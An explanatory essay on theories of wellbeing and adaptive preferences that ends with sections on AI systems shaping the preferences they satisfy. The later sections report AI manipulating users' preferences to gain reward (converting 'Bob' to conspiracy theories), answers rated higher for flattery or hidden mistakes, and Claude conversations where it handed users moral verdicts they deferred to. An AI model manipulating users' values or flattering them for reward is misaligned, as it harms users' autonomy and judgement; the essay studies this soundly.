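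Forrester's remaining objection is that coherence shows at most that people shouldn't enter the machine, not that they are worse off inside. Mara's managed life still scores 16, however badly her new wants fit her old ones. Forrester accepts that having no reason to enter differs from being no better off inside. But he assumes that people have most self-interested reason to do what would make them best off, and he asks what, other than being better off outside, could give a subjectivist a self-interested reason to stay out.

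Mara might have a reason not to enter the machine that isn't about her own good, such as loyalty to her friend, but that wouldn't explain why people pity someone already inside. If the machine had altered a woman at birth and she had never wanted anything to be different, she would have had no earlier desires to abandon and no choice to make. Many people will still think her life is going badly for her, and if they are right, something about the life itself must make it bad for her.

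### Desires that fit their objects

Forrester's own solution is that desires, like many other attitudes, can be right or wrong about their objects. Fear is fitting when its object could harm you, and admiration is fitting when its object is admirable. He thinks that to desire something is to represent it as good, so a desire is fitting when its object is desirable. A satisfied desire then benefits a person more the more fitting it is. If f measures how fitting each desire is, from 0 to 1, the total benefit from satisfied desires is

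B = f₁s₁ + f₂s₂ + … + fₙsₙ

Suppose Mara's desire for friendship rates 0.9 for fittingness and each of her new desires rates 0.2. If the manager leaves her alone, she gets 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 from her friendship. If it replaces her desires, she gets 0.2 × 16 = 3.2. The desire machine does badly for the same reason, since it would make her desire every injustice that occurs, and such desires are unfitting. A standing desire for everything to stay as it is is also unfitting.

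The manager could respond by making the new desires stronger. If it triples their strength, they give her 0.2 × 48 = 9.6 and she is better off managed, because Forrester allows unfitting desires to have some value. Forrester could answer that a desire's strength can also be unfitting, just as terror is too strong a response to a harmless spider, and that no desire should count for more than its object deserves.

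The proposal also departs from subjectivism, as Forrester acknowledges, because how good something is for Mara now depends partly on a standard that her own desires don't set. He thinks the departure is moderate because what is desirable can differ from one individual to another. For example, it is fitting for his dog to desire dog food, but not for him to. Wall and Sobel (2025), in *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, suggest a stricter test, which identifies a subjective theory by the role it gives to attitudes that nothing warrants. A thoroughgoing subjectivist holds that liking something can make it good for you even if nothing justifies the liking. Forrester requires desires to be fitting before they count in full, so by this test he gives up a central part of subjectivism.

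A subjectivist might look for a standard of fit that depends only on the person. *Desire's Own Reasons*, forthcoming in the *Journal of the American Philosophical Association*, offers one, on which a desire is correct if getting its object would satisfy the person who has it. Satisfying the person is different from satisfying the desire, since someone may get exactly the ice cream they wanted and find it disappointing. Such disappointments normally weaken a desire, and imagining them can too, while satisfying experiences strengthen it.

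This standard explains what is wrong with wanting things that always let you down, but it doesn't rule out the desire machine. The machine's users are never disappointed, so all their desires meet the standard. If Forrester wants to say that they are badly off, he needs a standard that doesn't depend on how they respond.

### Can anything you love be replaced?

The manager could also choose replacements that are entirely fitting. It might replace Mara's love for her friend with an equally warm love for someone just as kind, and add a passion for the violin. Nothing in the weighted sum counts against this, yet Mara would surely refuse.

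In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, St. Jules discusses a similar case, adapted from Richard Arneson. Arneson is happily married to Sam, loves his family and friends, and is devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would make him want only to learn about the world, so he would leave them all behind and spend his days reading science. He would have no false beliefs about his life, and he would be even more satisfied over his lifetime. If more satisfaction is always better for a person, he should take the pill. On that view, everything he loves is replaceable, and he becomes what Rawls critically called a "bare person". St. Jules thinks the pill could be worse for him if he would rather keep his attachments.

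Dorsey's example of Faith, which St. Jules quotes, separates the effect of changing someone's values from the amount of satisfaction. Faith is an Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut and would succeed if she took the final tests. She could instead take a pill that would make her prefer to remain a highly regarded pilot. Either way she gets what she wants, but Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be imprudent. However, becoming an astronaut may also seem the greater achievement, which could influence our judgment of the case. A better test would be a pill that turned a future astronaut into an equally successful surgeon.

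People are often wrong about what is best for them, so Arneson might be undervaluing the life the pill offers. St. Jules answers that people usually make this mistake by neglecting attitudes they have or will have. A young man who saves nothing, for example, ignores what he will want when he is old. But if Arneson refuses the pill, he never has the attitudes it would have given him, so he isn't neglecting them. This reasoning is a form of the reactive view, on which creating and satisfying new desires doesn't in itself benefit anyone.

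The argument explains why Mara's case differs from growing up. A child will have adult desires whatever anyone does, so we should take them into account now. The argument can also allow people to cultivate new tastes. St. Jules points out in reply to a reader that people who change their own preferences by practice usually want to. A harder case is a man who never wanted children, has one by accident and comes to adore her. His love depends on her birth, so by this argument it doesn't count in favour of having her, though he would say that having her was the best thing that ever happened to him.

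St. Jules considers a mixed view that would give new attitudes some weight but require the gain to exceed a threshold. The father's gain might exceed it while Mara's does not. But the threshold looks arbitrary, and a manager could raise Mara's gain above it by making her new desires stronger. St. Jules's own reason for rejecting the mixed view is that it still imposes other people's attitudes on the person.

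Someone might say instead that Arneson's two sets of attitudes can't be compared. Arneson wrote that if a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, we should on balance be "neither glad nor sad" for the friend's sake. St. Jules objects that we would then have no reason, for the friend's sake, to prevent the accident. The same objection applies to Shogenji if he calls the comparison between Mara's two lives indeterminate.

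St. Jules's own view protects Mara only until the manager has finished changing what she wants. Afterwards she wants her evenings by the river. If someone restored her old wants, she could look back and judge the manager's change a mistake. But until then, restoring them would be another replacement against her wishes, so the considerations that counted against the manager's change also count against reversing it.

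### Are values harder to change than desires?

Value theories seem to have an advantage here because, as Raibley points out, values are harder to change than desires. If there is no shortcut to realising values, that also fits the common belief that living well is difficult.

Raibley is writing about people who try to change their own values. Someone who decides tonight to stop caring about her sister will probably fail, but that is because of human psychology and the methods people have now. A manager with Forrester's surgical machine or St. Jules's pill may have no such difficulty, and if it succeeds, the fact that other people would have struggled is no reason to discount the result. To that extent, Raibley's claim explains why shortcuts are rare but doesn't show that they would fail to make someone better off.

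Under his definition of valuing, the manager has to do more than give Mara a strong urge to go to the river, because she must also identify with it stably. This stability requirement also helps with an objection to desire theories. *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires* (Mariqueo-Russell, 2023) argues that these theories misjudge how much fleeting and long-standing desires matter to wellbeing. If valuing requires stability, a desire that appeared this morning is not yet a value, however strong it is. But a manager can meet this requirement by making a more thorough change and waiting.

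The own-activity condition is a more principled defence. People who have used the desire machine approve of everything but do nothing, so they realise no values through their own activity. They also fall far short of Raibley's model agent. Better technology wouldn't change this verdict, because a more effective desire machine would only make people more passive. But the manager could give Mara a love of the violin that gets her up early to practise, and she could realise that value as fully as anyone else.

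Tiberius's requirement that values suit a person's emotions creates a further obstacle. If the manager makes Mara value solitude but leaves her affectionate temperament alone, she will be lonely by the river without knowing why, and her new value won't be appropriate for her. The manager would have to change her temperament too. If it changed enough, we could doubt whether the contented woman by the river is Mara at all. St. Jules regards killing someone and replacing them with a happier person as a more extreme version of the same thing. But the point at which she would stop being Mara is vague, and people survive large changes of temperament caused by illness, religion or old age.

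Short of that limit, a value theorist also has to choose whether to judge the result by Mara's old values or her new ones. Tiberius judges a life by the values the person fulfils over time, and fulfilment requires the person to go on caring about them. If the manager acts when Mara is 50, she stops pursuing values she has spent decades trying to fulfil, and has less time to make up for the loss by fulfilling new ones. If it acts when she is 15, she loses much less and may live by her new values for the rest of her life. Anyone who thinks the early replacement is just as bad for her will need to object to how she acquired her new values.

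## Does it matter how a person came by their values?

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour and walks away. Jon Elster borrowed the story for his book *Sour Grapes* (1983), and philosophers now use it as the standard illustration of an adaptive preference, a preference that someone forms or changes because their options are limited. If the fox wanted the grapes with a strength of 5, then by the simple desire theory his wellbeing is −5 while he still wants them and 0 once he doesn't, so he is 5 points better off without getting any grapes.

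Elster thought satisfied preferences were a poor test of how well a society treats people, since a society can limit what they have until they stop wanting more. He also denied that the fox's new preference is autonomous, because it came from a process that the fox neither chose nor noticed. He contrasted this with what he called character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what they can get. The Stoic philosopher Epictetus, a former slave, recommended something similar when he advised people to want things to happen as they do happen.

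### Wanting little because little is available

People with adaptive preferences have typically scaled back their desires to fit what is probable or at least possible, according to *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010). Few writers would disregard such preferences completely. The most troubling examples involve severe deprivation. The economist Amartya Sen wrote about destitute labourers and subordinated wives who learn to take pleasure in small mercies. He cited a survey near Calcutta the year after the Bengal famine of 1943, in which nearly half of the widowers but hardly any of the widows said they were ill or in indifferent health. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and didn't consider their conditions unhealthy until a government programme taught them otherwise. Both concluded that we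 should judge how people are doing by what they can do and be, rather than by how content they are.

Desire theorists can explain part of what is wrong in these cases. The women in Andhra Pradesh changed their minds when they got more information, so an idealised theory can count the clean water as good for them before they wanted it. A widow who is not bothered by her poor health probably still wants other things that it prevents. But neither explanation covers someone who knows all the facts and has stopped wanting anything better.

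A patient manager could bring Mara to this point without directly altering her mind or lying to her. It could persuade her landlord to pave the ground behind her house, and her employer to give her so much work that she can't write. At first her score would stay at 0. After several years she might stop wanting the book and the garden, and her score would rise to 8. If she then came to love reading in bed as much as she once wanted the book (6), and a pot of basil as much as she once wanted the garden (2), she would reach 16. She would have had the same score if the manager had given her the book and the garden.

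Value theories don't clearly do better. Reading may suit Mara's emotions, and it meets the own-activity condition because she does it herself.

It is unclear whether having fewer options is itself bad for Mara. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* examines this idea because many philosophers have used it to argue that disability makes people worse off. Options are hard to count. A drinks menu offers two if we distinguish only water from sugary drinks, and six if we list every drink. Having more options can also make people indecisive and prone to regret. Goods such as knowledge and achievement come in so many forms that most people may have more ways of getting them than they need. If so, Mara may get from reading much of what she would have got from writing.

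The same entry discusses a less obvious drawback, which is that people with fewer ways of getting something good are at greater risk of losing it. If Mara's eyesight fails, she will miss having somewhere to dig. But this risk seems too small to explain why people object to the manager, since most of them would still object if her eyesight never failed.

### Sumner's requirement

L.W. Sumner explains this more directly. Raibley reports that Sumner thinks any adequate theory must make people's wellbeing depend on what they themselves care about. If someone else has shaped a person's concerns, it is doubtful how far those concerns are the person's own. So Sumner counts satisfaction with one's life as wellbeing only if it is autonomous as well as informed.

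A person's satisfaction is uninformed only if they are missing a fact that would change how they feel about their life. Mara's contentment is uninformed if she would be furious to learn who arranged the paving, but not if she wouldn't care. Years of having no choice might be why she wouldn't care, though, and the autonomy requirement is meant to deal with that. Sumner had in mind influences such as indoctrination, brainwashing and social roles that people learn too early to question. He presumes that people are right about how their own lives are going unless there is reason to think they are uninformed or not autonomous.

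Raibley objects that theories based on people's assessments of their lives have difficulty with anyone who rarely makes one. This is awkward for Sumner, because the people whose adaptation worries us most may be too tired or busy to assess their lives. Even when someone has a settled view of their life, Sumner has to explain what makes that view autonomous. It might be that they had real alternatives, that they endorse their values now, or that they acquired them in the right way.

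The usual test case is the happy slave, an imagined man enslaved since childhood who takes pride in serving the household well and has no wish to leave. If autonomy requires real alternatives, his satisfaction doesn't count, which is what most people would hope. But the requirement rules out too much. John Locke imagined a man who wakes in a locked room with someone he has longed to talk to. He stays gladly and never tries the door, and the lock doesn't seem to make his evening any worse. A girl who grows up on an island where everybody fishes, and who loves fishing, also seems to benefit from it even if no other work is available. The requirement also fails to stop a manager that has made Mara indifferent to her friend, because the manager can leave the friend's telephone number beside her bed, confident that she won't use it.

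In the 1970s, Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin argued that autonomy depends mainly on whether people endorse their own desires. On this view, the islander is autonomous as long as she wholeheartedly approves of her love of fishing. But the happy slave is also autonomous if he approves of his devotion to the household, and so is Mara if the manager has supplied her approval along with the new desire.

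An example from the philosopher Alfred Mele suggests that we need to look at how a person came by their values. Ann is an exceptionally hard-working philosopher who developed her values over many years. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but cares about other things too. Their dean, who wants more publications, hires brainwashers to study Ann and give Beth the same values overnight. Both women now wholeheartedly endorse their devotion to work, so we can tell which of them is autonomous only from their pasts, not from their present states of mind.

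A historical requirement handles Beth and Mara well. It also discounts the satisfaction of a slave whose owners trained him to be content, but not that of a slave who reached contentment by his own reflection, as Epictetus might have done. Children are a harder case. Nobody chooses their first values, and parents shape them through praise, example and repetition long before a child can assess an argument. If that influence is enough to make values non-autonomous, nobody's satisfaction counts. If it isn't, we need to know how it differs from the slave's training. The difference may be that a good upbringing leaves the child able to question it later. This is plausible, but it makes the test what people can do with their values rather than how they got them, and a manager could leave Mara's ability to question hers intact.

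It is also unclear why history should matter so much to wellbeing. Mele was writing about autonomy and moral responsibility. We might well give Beth less credit than Ann for her dedication, and think that the dean had no business interfering. But if Beth loves her work as much as Ann does ten years later, it would be strange to tell her that finishing a book does her no good. Her history is a reason to doubt that the change was good for her, since it took away the other things she cared about, but she could still benefit from what she cares about now.

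### When the approval was produced too

People who want to rely on endorsement might require a person to endorse the standards behind her approval too. Suppose the manager has made Mara value her evenings alone by the river, and she approves of this because she thinks peace matters more than company. If the manager also gave her that standard, she may still approve of it because she thinks calm people see things more clearly. But the manager may have given her that belief too. Each approval relies on a further standard, and we can always ask where that standard came from.

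We could stop the regress by requiring a standard that nothing outside Mara produced, but no one has such a standard. Her original love of company came from her temperament, her parents and the town she grew up in. Using the values she had before the manager acted works better for an adult, but it raises the same question about how she formed those values as a child.

A more modest reply is that values don't need to rest on a foundation. Otto Neurath compared people revising their beliefs to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, one plank at a time, while standing on the rest. Mara could examine any one of her values in the same way, using the others. If the manager has changed only her attitude to solitude, then her loyalty, her memories and her affectionate temperament may all give her reasons to reject the change. This does protect her, and it explains why changing everything at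 once seems much more sinister than changing one thing.

But this works only if enough of her other values are independent of the manager. A manager that replaces all of them can choose new ones that support one another. It can also change her values gradually, so that at each step Mara judges the latest change by standards she already holds, and approves it. From her present values alone, we couldn't tell her from someone who had reached the same values by thinking hard about her life. So endorsement alone can't show that a change was good for her, however many levels of it we require.

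### In defence of adapting

Nearly everyone's preferences depend partly on what was available, and we usually admire people who adapt well. Suppose a violinist injures her hand, takes up teaching because she can no longer perform, and comes to prefer it. Few would say her preference is worthless because an injury led to it.

Bruckner (2009), in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many preferences other philosophers dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He distinguishes the good ones from the bad by the person's own appraisal. His *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011) adds that people should reflect on how they came to have a preference as well as on its object. The violinist can do both and be glad that she teaches. Perhaps Mara can too. If she learns that the manager paved over her ground and buried her in work, and on reflection still prefers reading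 to writing, her preference seems to pass Bruckner's test. That is a little uncomfortable, but nobody has tampered with her judgement, and she may know better than we do whether she would have finished the book. The test is much less convincing when the manager has also produced the appraisal.

The dispute has practical consequences for disabled people, many of whom say they are happy as they are. Sceptics often explain this away as adaptation. In *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?*, Marsh (2019) reports an objection that the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes made in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009). Barnes argues that the same explanation would discredit far too much, since someone could equally tell gay people, or women, that their contentment only shows how well they have adapted to an unfortunate condition. She also holds that stigma leads many people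 to dismiss what disabled people say about their own lives, which Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice.

Marsh is sympathetic but thinks we should distinguish between the claims people make. A woman who has been deaf since birth is in an excellent position to know that she is happy and values being deaf, but a weaker one to know that she would have been no better off if she could hear, because she has never heard anything. Hearing people are equally badly placed to say that they would have been less happy deaf. Marsh also points out that the testimony is mixed. In one study he cites, 58 per cent of people with locked-in syndrome, which leaves them conscious but almost completely paralysed, did not want to be resuscitated if their hearts stopped.

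None of this supports a general distrust of disabled people's judgement. Stramondo (2021), in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, argues that blanket claims that disabled people's preferences are distorted fail, whether we object to adaptive preferences because they lack autonomy or because they lead people away from their wellbeing. We have to look at particular cases. Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, adds that a preference can be a poor guide to just policy without being a poor guide to the person's interests. A wheelchair user who no longer wants to go to a theatre with no ramp may be right that she has better things to do, but her contentment doesn't show that it is just for the theatre to have no ramp.

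Dale Dorsey argued in 2017 that adaptation is a distraction. He held that if the usual examples are troubling, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive, and he took no position on whether they are troubling. Varying the cause of a preference supports his claim. Two women might both be content with husbands who beat them, one because she hoped for something better and gave up, the other because of a blow to the head. The second woman's preference is no less disturbing, even though it isn't adaptive. The violinist's preference isn't disturbing at all, and it is adaptive.

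*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies to Dorsey that some but not all adaptive preferences involve an error in reasoning, in which people change the meaning of the reasons behind their preference. An applicant might want a job because it is demanding, fail to get it, and then decide that "demanding" just means exhausting. The fox fits this description fairly well, but Mara doesn't if she admits that finishing a book would have been wonderful and just no longer wants to. Even someone who has reasoned badly may gain something, as the applicant would if he came to love the quiet job he took instead.

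If Dorsey is right, the two women's cases trouble us because the women are beaten and accept it. A subjectivist can object that the beatings hurt and frustrate the women's other desires. But a subjectivist who wants to say that the women would be badly off even without the pain and frustration can no longer cite adaptation as the reason. An objective-list theorist does not have this problem.

### Tiberius on the happy slave

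The happy slave poses the same problem for Tiberius's theory as the man who counts grass. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds it hard to accept that a life of slavery could go well for someone who values it only because they have adapted to oppression. Tiberius concedes that it could under certain conditions, but she denies that the slave's contentment is enough to make it go well.

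Her theory lets us criticise the slave's values by appealing to other things he cares about. He may love his wife and children, whom his owner can sell at any time. If he cares about his health or enjoys learning, his owner controls those too. He may also have feelings he has learned to suppress, in which case his devotion to the household may not be an appropriate value for him. An actual enslaved person would almost certainly have concerns like these, so the theory gives us grounds to condemn nearly every real case.

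But this criticism has to start from something in the slave's own outlook. A slave might have no family, have feelings that fully support his devotion, endorse that devotion whenever he thinks about it, and have an owner who never prevents him from doing anything he values. His values would then meet all of Tiberius's conditions, and she would have no grounds to criticise them. She could add a condition that rules out values acquired through oppression, but she would have to explain why a value's origin matters if the value now suits the person in every way. Or she could say that freedom is good for him whatever he cares about, but she would then be giving up the central idea of her theory.

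Raibley has a further objection, because his model takes into account how secure a person's success is. The slave succeeds only while his owner remains kind, so Raibley can say that the slave is doing less well than a free servant with the same values and daily routine. That seems right, although the objection weakens as the owner becomes more reliable, and it would hardly apply to a manager that never changes its mind.

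### Telling education from manipulation

Teachers and parents change what people care about, and hardly anyone thinks this is always bad for those people. If we could say what separates education from manipulation, we might be able to exclude the manager without also excluding teachers and parents.

One proposal is that educators can be open about what they are doing. A music teacher can tell a pupil that she hopes he will come to love Bach and still succeed, whereas subliminal advertising depends on people not noticing it. Ben Colburn similarly argued that defective adaptive preferences come from covert influences. Bruckner argues that Colburn doesn't show what is wrong with them. Colburn considers someone who learns the real cause of her preference for ice cream and keeps it anyway. Bruckner thinks that Colburn overlooks the difference between what first caused a preference and what now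 sustains it. That difference seems important here, since she may have acquired the taste through a trick but kept it because ice cream is delicious.

Openness also fails as a general test of manipulation. A mother who wants her teenage son to read might leave good novels around the house and never mention them, knowing that he would avoid anything she recommended. Her plan works only if he doesn't notice it, but few people would say that she manipulated him in a way that makes his love of reading suspect. A sect, on the other hand, might tell recruits in advance that a month of chanting, isolation and very little sleep will make them believe, and then use those methods to convert them.

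Another proposal is that education works by giving people reasons they can assess. This would exclude the sect's methods and the surgery in Forrester's desire machine. It would also exclude much of how young children are raised, since parents teach two-year-olds to share mainly by praising them when they do. And a manager can change someone's values using only reasons she can assess. Suppose it sends Mara a true story every morning about a friendship that ended in betrayal, and never sends one about a friendship that lasted. Every story is relevant to how far she should trust her friend, and she thinks about each one carefully. After a year she prefers to be alone. Each story was good evidence, but the manager selected the stories to produce this result.

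Requiring a balanced selection would pose a problem for subjectivists. Teachers have to select too, and someone who teaches children about slavery doesn't give half the lessons to its defenders. To decide what counts as balanced, we need some view of what a reasonable person would conclude about values, and subjectivists want to avoid relying on one.

The remaining proposal is that people should be able to reverse the change. If Mara can get her old values back whenever she likes, the change seems less like something imposed on her. But a literate adult can't go back to seeing only shapes on a street sign, and nobody thinks that makes reading lessons manipulative. Elster even treated irreversibility as a mark of learning. If someone comes to prefer the city after living there and still prefers it after moving back to the country, he may have learned something about both. If his preference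 changes with every move, he has probably just adapted to wherever he is. A manager could also easily meet the requirement by letting Mara restore her old values at any time while making sure she never wants to.

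## What happens when AI systems shape the preferences they satisfy?

The manager in the examples so far sets out to change Mara, but an AI system can change the people who use it even if nobody built it to do so. Video and shopping sites use recommender systems, programs that choose what to show each user. Some developers train these systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to the most total reward. If every click counts equally as reward, the system can collect more by finding things a person already likes, or by showing things that gradually change what the person likes so that they click on more of its later suggestions.

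In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) explain how AI systems can accidentally shape the preferences they satisfy. Developers usually treat behaviour as evidence of what people prefer, but behaviour often produces the preference. Someone who clicks on a suggested video out of boredom may come to like videos of that kind. The system then suggests more of them, which strengthens the preference.

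A similar problem can arise with chat assistants. Developers commonly collect people's ratings of an assistant's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and use its predictions as the reward when training the assistant. An answer can get a higher rating because it flatters the reader, sounds authoritative or hides a mistake, even if it is no better.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

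Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave this problem a mathematical form. Standard models of reinforcement learning have one fixed reward function, which scores each action in each situation. In their model the function can change, and the system can influence how it changes. The model has five elements:

- a set S of states of the world
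- a set Θ of states of mind, where each θ covers anything that affects how the person evaluates things, including preferences, beliefs and emotions
- a set A of actions open to the system
- a rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of each next state of the world and of mind, given the present ones and the system's action
- a reward function R_θ for each state of mind, which scores events as the person would score them in that state

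In one of their examples, Bob naturally dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist who loves them, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob scores the first showing at −100, but by the next step he is a conspiracy theorist and scores each further showing at +100.

Suppose doing nothing scores 0, and the system adds up the score Bob gives at each step. Showing him conspiracy theories every time totals −100 over one step, 0 over two (−100 + 100), and 100 over three (−100 + 100 + 100). Over any period longer than two steps, the system gets the highest total by converting Bob and keeping him converted.

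The natural Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob wants it always to do so, even if he loses interest. No plan is best by both standards, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity. Most of us would side with the natural Bob. But the same numbers could apply to a pupil who hates his first violin lesson and loves all the later ones, and in his case the influence looks welcome. So we can't tell from the mathematics alone which changes are legitimate.

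The paper also gives a general result for people who have two possible states of mind and can't change back. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then over a long enough period the system does best by changing the person. Any initial upset reduces the total reward by a fixed amount, which the higher rewards eventually make up for. Suppose a system can't supply Mara's book or her garden but can rewrite her wants, which would take her from 0 to 16 a day. Over a long enough period, it will gain by rewriting them, however much she hates the process. If it could supply the book and the garden, she would score 16 either way and the incentive would disappear. The danger is therefore greatest where people want things that are hard to provide.

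Developers could try to remove the incentive by training systems to maximize only the immediate reward. That would stop a system from converting Bob, but it would encourage clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. A system trained to maximize longer-term reward would have an incentive to avoid clickbait.

### Whose evaluation should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer could give a system. The objectives differ mainly in which of a person's possible states of mind is used to evaluate what happens, so the choice between old and new values comes up again, and here engineers have to make it. The table shows what each objective implies for Bob if he starts in his natural state.

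| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Result for Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converted, if there are more than two steps | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converted, even in a single step | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Left alone | Locks in early preferences |
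| Natural shifts reward | That of the person as they would have become without the system | Left alone | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences beyond that |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system may not alter how their preferences develop | Left alone | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, ignoring the future | Left alone | Permits clickbait |
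| Privileged reward | One evaluation that the developer picks as correct | Depends on the choice | Someone has to make the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every evaluation the person could come to have | Left alone | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward gives a system the most freedom to manipulate. Carroll and colleagues think it is also the objective that most resembles the usual way of training chat assistants, since people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

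Initial reward seems safer because the system gains nothing by making a person easier to please, but it can still go wrong, as in an example the paper adapts from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't doing anything about it. An AI assistant could motivate him. If he became a poet, he would hate it and would score each step of that life at −10. A system that uses Derek's initial evaluation will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he gets. Natural shifts reward has the same result, because without the system Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

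Six of the eight objectives can therefore produce influence that people wouldn't want. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid this at the price of forbidding nearly everything in many settings. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which a plan has if, for every state of mind θ that the person could come to have,

expected total reward under the plan, scored by θ ≥ expected total reward if the system does nothing, scored by θ

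The system may influence a person only if every possible version of that person would be at least as well served by its plan as by its absence. Among the plans that pass this test, the system chooses one that it can't improve for one version of the person without making it worse for another.

This would protect Mara from having her wants replaced, since the managed life scores −16 by her old wants and being left alone scores 0. But it also rules out actions because of objections she would have only in states of mind she will never be in. If the system can make Mara hate gardens, it is not allowed to plant one for her, because she would object if she hated them. A system with more ways of changing people is therefore allowed to do fewer things for them. Treatment for paranoia could likewise be ruled out because the patient would object to it while paranoid.

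Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers may have to either build systems that do very little or make contested judgements about which influence is acceptable. They are somewhat reassured that people manage to help each other without a theory of how to do it. Their examples show that each objective can go wrong, but don't measure how often real systems change people, or by how much.

### Changes people would permit

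One way to make those judgements is to ask people what they think of the change. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation, and they describe two kinds of preference that help to tell these apart. Meta-preferences are about what one's preferences are, as when someone with sexist instincts wishes not to have them. Preference-change preferences are about how one's preferences come about. Someone who wants to like vegetables might be glad to get there through cooking lessons, but object to a system that hid messages in her favourite programmes. Both methods could satisfy her meta-preference, but she has reason to object to the second.

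They think people have strong reason to want methods of change that aren't manipulative, that serve their own interests and that help them towards their goals. They take one account of manipulation from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who says an influence is manipulative if it fails to engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. A site that makes cancelling a subscription slow and confusing fails the other two conditions, since it discourages people from doing what is best for them.

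They also criticise the appeal to idealised desires, arguing that relying on calm, informed reflection is itself a meta-preference that not everyone shares. Some people feel that they learn what they really want when they are excited or in love. If so, a system can't determine someone's interests just by calculating what that person would want on reflection, because it must first determine how much authority the person gives to reflection.

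This improves on the model of Carroll and colleagues, who acknowledge that their reward functions express preferences about influence only indirectly. In their model, Bob can object to being shown conspiracy theories, but not separately to becoming a person who enjoys them. Adding such objections would help only as long as the system didn't change them. A manager that also supplies Mara's approval would change hers.

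It is also unclear how much weight these meta-preferences should have. Franklin and colleagues say that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. That seems right, since someone who loves football and mildly wishes he liked opera may still be better off watching football. But if permission to change someone depends on comparing the strengths of his preferences, a system that affects those strengths can change whether it has permission.

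### Asking Claude who is right

There is some evidence from real use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with the AI assistant Claude over a week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They look for "situational disempowerment", the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic to their values, or their actions are misaligned with those values. They use "values" in roughly the same way as value fulfilment theorists, to mean deep principles that guide someone across many situations rather than passing preferences.

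To illustrate the second condition, they imagine someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. He knows that the forest matters ecologically. While talking to an assistant, he comes under pressure he doesn't notice and adopts the view that economic needs should come first. He has all the facts right, but his judgement no longer reflects what matters to him.

Researchers can't observe a person's authentic values in a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measure the potential for distortion. Value judgements have this potential when a user hands moral judgements over to the assistant, because its values could then replace the user's. On their scale, the potential is absent if Claude helps someone clarify their own values, moderate if the person regularly asks questions like whether they are a good person, and severe if the person systematically leaves moral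 judgement to Claude. One version of Claude filtered out conversations where the issue hardly arises, such as requests for help with code, and another rated the rest.

Anthropic gives these approximate frequencies in its own account of the study:

| Potential for distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
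| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but there could still be many of them because people talk to AI assistants so often. If people had a hundred million conversations a day with assistants like this one, a rate of 1 in 2,100 would mean about 48,000 a day with severe potential for distorted value judgements. The risk also depends heavily on the subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

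In the 7,883 conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgements, Claude most often judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". It also told people what to do about their relationships without asking what they cared about. The users had nearly always asked for a verdict, with questions like "am I wrong?", and they rarely disagreed with the answer. Anthropic concludes that people were voluntarily giving up their judgement and that Claude went along with it. The company has an interest in that reading, but the users' requests support it. These requests also make the users quite unlike Mara, whose manager acts on her without being asked.

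People ask friends whether they behaved badly at a party, and a good friend may just tell them. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone needn't be harmful, and that the harm depends on whether it leads to judgements that aren't the person's own. Their definition works best for someone whose values stay the same while their judgements move away from those values. If an assistant gradually changed the values too, the new judgements would fit the new values, and it would be unclear what made the judgements inauthentic.

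### What the ratings show

Claude users can rate a conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 rated conversations, a separate sample from the 1.5 million. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher thumbs-up rate than average, whether the distortion concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions. If a developer used such ratings as a reward, training could make the assistant more likely to give verdicts.

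The share of thumbs up fell below average when there were signs that users had actually made value judgements or taken actions that weren't true to their values. Many had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated the conversations well, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

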